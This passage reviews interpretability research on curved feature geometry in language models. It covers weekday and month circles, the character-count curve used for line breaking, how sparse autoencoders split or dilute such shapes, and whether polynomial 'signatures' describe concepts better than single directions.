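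Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They moved the representation of "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector. The circle alone is not enough to answer the questions correctly, since GPT-2 also has one but got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, compared with 31 for Mistral.

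A more complex curve appears when a model has to break lines of text at a fixed width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line. They averaged the residual stream vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a winding curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Ten dictionary features cover the curve. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and two or three are active at a time.

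Removing this six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the model's loss only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count within the subspace changed whether the model broke the line. The model also has a curve for the line width, which it infers from earlier lines. Some attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at an offset, so their scores are highest when a particular number of characters remains. Several heads with different offsets combine to give a precise estimate of that number.

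Individual neurons can also cover such a curve. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined eight transcoder features with clear peaks at particular line positions. Seven followed the activation curve of a single neuron, although one did not match its neuron's weights. In that layer, dividing the line into overlapping ranges therefore seems to be part of how the model works, not just a result of training a dictionary. This division is compatible with a continuous curve, because the activations of overlapping detectors can serve as coordinates along it.

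### Does the model use the whole shape?

A smooth curve through a few points does not show that the space between them means anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether it does for the weekday circle, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved the vector for a day around the circle at layer 2 and measured how the output changed. It changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states. The change was smoother when they intervened at layer 28, close to the output.

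Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day toward its neighbours, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, though neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of about the same size. Moving a day halfway to its neighbour along the circle changed the hour the model predicted by at most about a minute, while moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

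When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the vector moved toward the centre along the spoke of one of them, so uncertainty did not fill the gaps between days either. Days of the week are naturally discrete, so other concepts may be more continuous. Part of the stepwise pattern came from the model's scores for the weekday names.

If each day of the week were an exact point on a circle, the seven points would determine the circle's signature at degree two or three. From degree four, the signature would overfit and fit only the seven days, so whether it represents the concept as a circle or a list would depend on the degree chosen.

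A model may represent a concept as a circle but calculate in another way. Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months with ordinary base-10 addition. It represents numbers on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 12. On the circle with period 10, 3 and 13 share a position.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained this model to place months and numbers closer to their ideal positions on these circles, without training it on the answers. Accuracy on 1,074 questions about months rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about the same as the 71.9% from training on correct answers. A similar method reduced the average error in placing line breaks from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, though ordinary training reduced it to 4.6.

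A further test complicates what seems like strong evidence that the circles matter. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circle positions into the original model, its accuracy on months rose by just one point, to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement. Training toward the ideal shape evidently also changed something outside the circles, and that change produced much of the benefit.

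### How sparse autoencoders divide up a shape

SAEs can reconstruct a curved shape, but they often spread it over many latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from the unit circle. Larger SAEs covered the circle with more latents, each active on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. The falling sum of amounts in the table above is one reason SAEs spread the shape this way.

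The worry is that a large SAE might use its extra latents to refine common shapes instead of finding rare features. Michaud and colleagues modelled this as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. They assumed that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that giving a feature $n$ latents reduces its loss in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta<\alpha$, refining common shapes stays worthwhile for so long that the number of features found grows only as

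$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, for example, ten times as many latents find only about five times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because a single very common curved feature took up so many of the latents.

It is unclear whether real SAEs have this problem. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs divided the shapes less finely. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle, along the axes. A likely reason is that a fixed threshold no longer corresponds to a fixed arc. A latent that fires when its dot product with the input exceeds 0.9 covers 26 degrees on either side of its direction at radius 1, but 63 degrees at radius 2, and never fires at radius 0.5. The day and month circles of Engels and colleagues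 vary in radius, so a varying radius is probably the more realistic case.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines real activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and distinguishes three outcomes. An SAE captures a shape if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it, as the three directions do for the circle. It shatters the shape if different latents cover separate parts. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many overlapping latents reconstruct the shape together.

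All five SAE designs tested mostly diluted the shapes, using far more latents to reconstruct a shape than the number of dimensions it occupied. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, peaking once a decade, and others responded to the decade, so no single latent shows that the years form one ordered concept.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that such shapes also help explain why separate training runs find different features. On the unit circle, three directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees work as well as three at 0, 120 and 240. But the closest pairs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required for a match, so no features would count as shared under their test, although the two dictionaries span the same plane. This explanation works less well when many latents cover the circle, because with eight evenly spaced directions, every latent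 has a match of at least 0.92 at any rotation.

### Each SAE design assumes a geometry

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, point out that a latent with a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary. A single latent can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. If two concepts lie on circles with the same centre, a latent that fires on any part of the inner circle must also fire on part of the outer one. A signature can separate the two circles because its equation includes the radius.

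The region where a TopK latent fires depends on the other latents and can be more complex. Hindupur and colleagues say TopK suits concepts that differ in angle. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, which amounts to assuming that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

They tested both limits on artificial data. On clusters at different distances from the origin, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached a perfect F1 score for a distant cluster but no more than 0.5 for a nearer one that no flat boundary could separate. On clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension, while the other designs adapted the number of active latents.

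Hindupur and colleagues propose an alternative, SpaDE, which measures the input's distance from learned example points. It scored 1.0 on both the near and the distant clusters. SpaDE makes its own assumption, that concepts are separated by distance, and it can split one concept into several. The choice of SAE partly determines which shapes a researcher can find, so failing to find a curved concept is weak evidence that the model lacks one.

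### Recovering shapes directly

One approach is to keep an ordinary SAE and group its latents. Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, to data on which latents were active together. For each pair, the model estimates how strongly one latent's activity favours or suppresses the other's, after accounting for the remaining latents. Either effect is a sign of a group, because latents that jointly span a shape tend to favour each other, while those that cover separate parts of it tend to suppress each other.

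This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without those concepts being specified in advance. It also found a previously unlabelled group for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Cosine similarity between decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, failed to separate the groups for colours, days and temperature. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call this kind of reassembly a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

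Another approach comes much closer to Li and colleagues. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replace each direction with a symmetric matrix $W_i$, so that the activation is a quadratic polynomial of the input:

$$z_i=x^{\top}W_i\,x$$

If $W_i$ is the identity matrix on a plane, then $z_i=x_1^2+x_2^2$, and one entry describes every circle around the origin. The training penalty subtracts a learned offset from each activation. An offset of 1 gives $x_1^2+x_2^2-1$, the polynomial in the unit circle's signature.

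Li and colleagues fit such a polynomial to be zero for members of a concept. The bilinear autoencoder is instead trained so that each activation stays near its offset for most inputs, and the few values far from the offset mark the concept. It also learns its matrices by gradient descent rather than computing them from a group of points, and it cannot distinguish $x$ from $-x$.

On Qwen 3.5 0.8B, entries that could combine several directions reconstructed activations better than entries limited to one. In one entry, uses of "drug" lay between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. When Dooms and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty across autoencoders, individual entries agreed only 15–50%, but the spaces they covered agreed more than 90% at similar sparsity levels. This would be expected if many sets of entries can describe the same shapes. They have not yet tested how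 removing an entry affects the model, so it is uncertain whether the model uses these shapes.

### What this means for concept signatures

The evidence supports the premise of Li and colleagues that some concepts are low-dimensional shapes, which single directions describe awkwardly. It does not show that models compute moment matrices or null spaces. Researchers found most of these shapes with principal component analysis, which uses averages of products of coordinates, much like a moment matrix for linear features. But they calculated those averages over many prompts, and nothing in these studies suggests that the model does the same.

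In the best-understood example, the model also uses information that a signature leaves out. To break a line correctly, Claude has to distinguish 42 written characters from 48, but a signature of the counting curve would give both the same score.

Some curves have no useful signature. In its three main dimensions, the counting curve resembles a helix. Any polynomial that is zero along an exact helix is also zero on the whole cylinder it winds around, so an exact signature would accept every point on the cylinder. Allowing small errors could narrow the set of accepted points for a short stretch of the curve, but it would bring back the problem of choosing a threshold.

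Context is a further difficulty because a residual stream vector is a sum of many features. Gupta and colleagues found that, in ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted the entire weekday circle. The scatter among vectors for one day was 0.65 times the circle's radius, and fell to 0.23 times the radius after the researchers subtracted the shift common to all seven days. Most of these vectors would not match a fixed signature unless the model first removed the effect of context. Feature dictionaries are designed to separate such sums into features, although they do so imperfectly.

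### Perhaps most features are still directions

Curved features may also be the exception. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of SAE directions by how irreducible they appeared. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers found few other interpretable examples and were unsure whether their method had missed some or few existed. Dooms and colleagues conclude that much of the structure they found is one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complex shapes.

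Even the weekday circle partly fits a dictionary of directions. The dictionary would have one entry for each day, and a smaller coefficient on an entry could represent less certainty about that day, since representations move straight toward the circle's center as certainty falls. The dictionary would not record the order of the days, but a researcher could recover it from the angles between the entries.

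For a feature that really is one direction $d$ of length one, a signature adds nothing. With linear features, it is

$$T=I-dd^{\top}$$

For vectors of 512 numbers, this matrix has 262,144 entries, but all of them can be computed from the 512 numbers in $d$. Every multiple of $d$, including negative ones, counts as a match and scores zero, so the score does not measure how strongly the feature is present.
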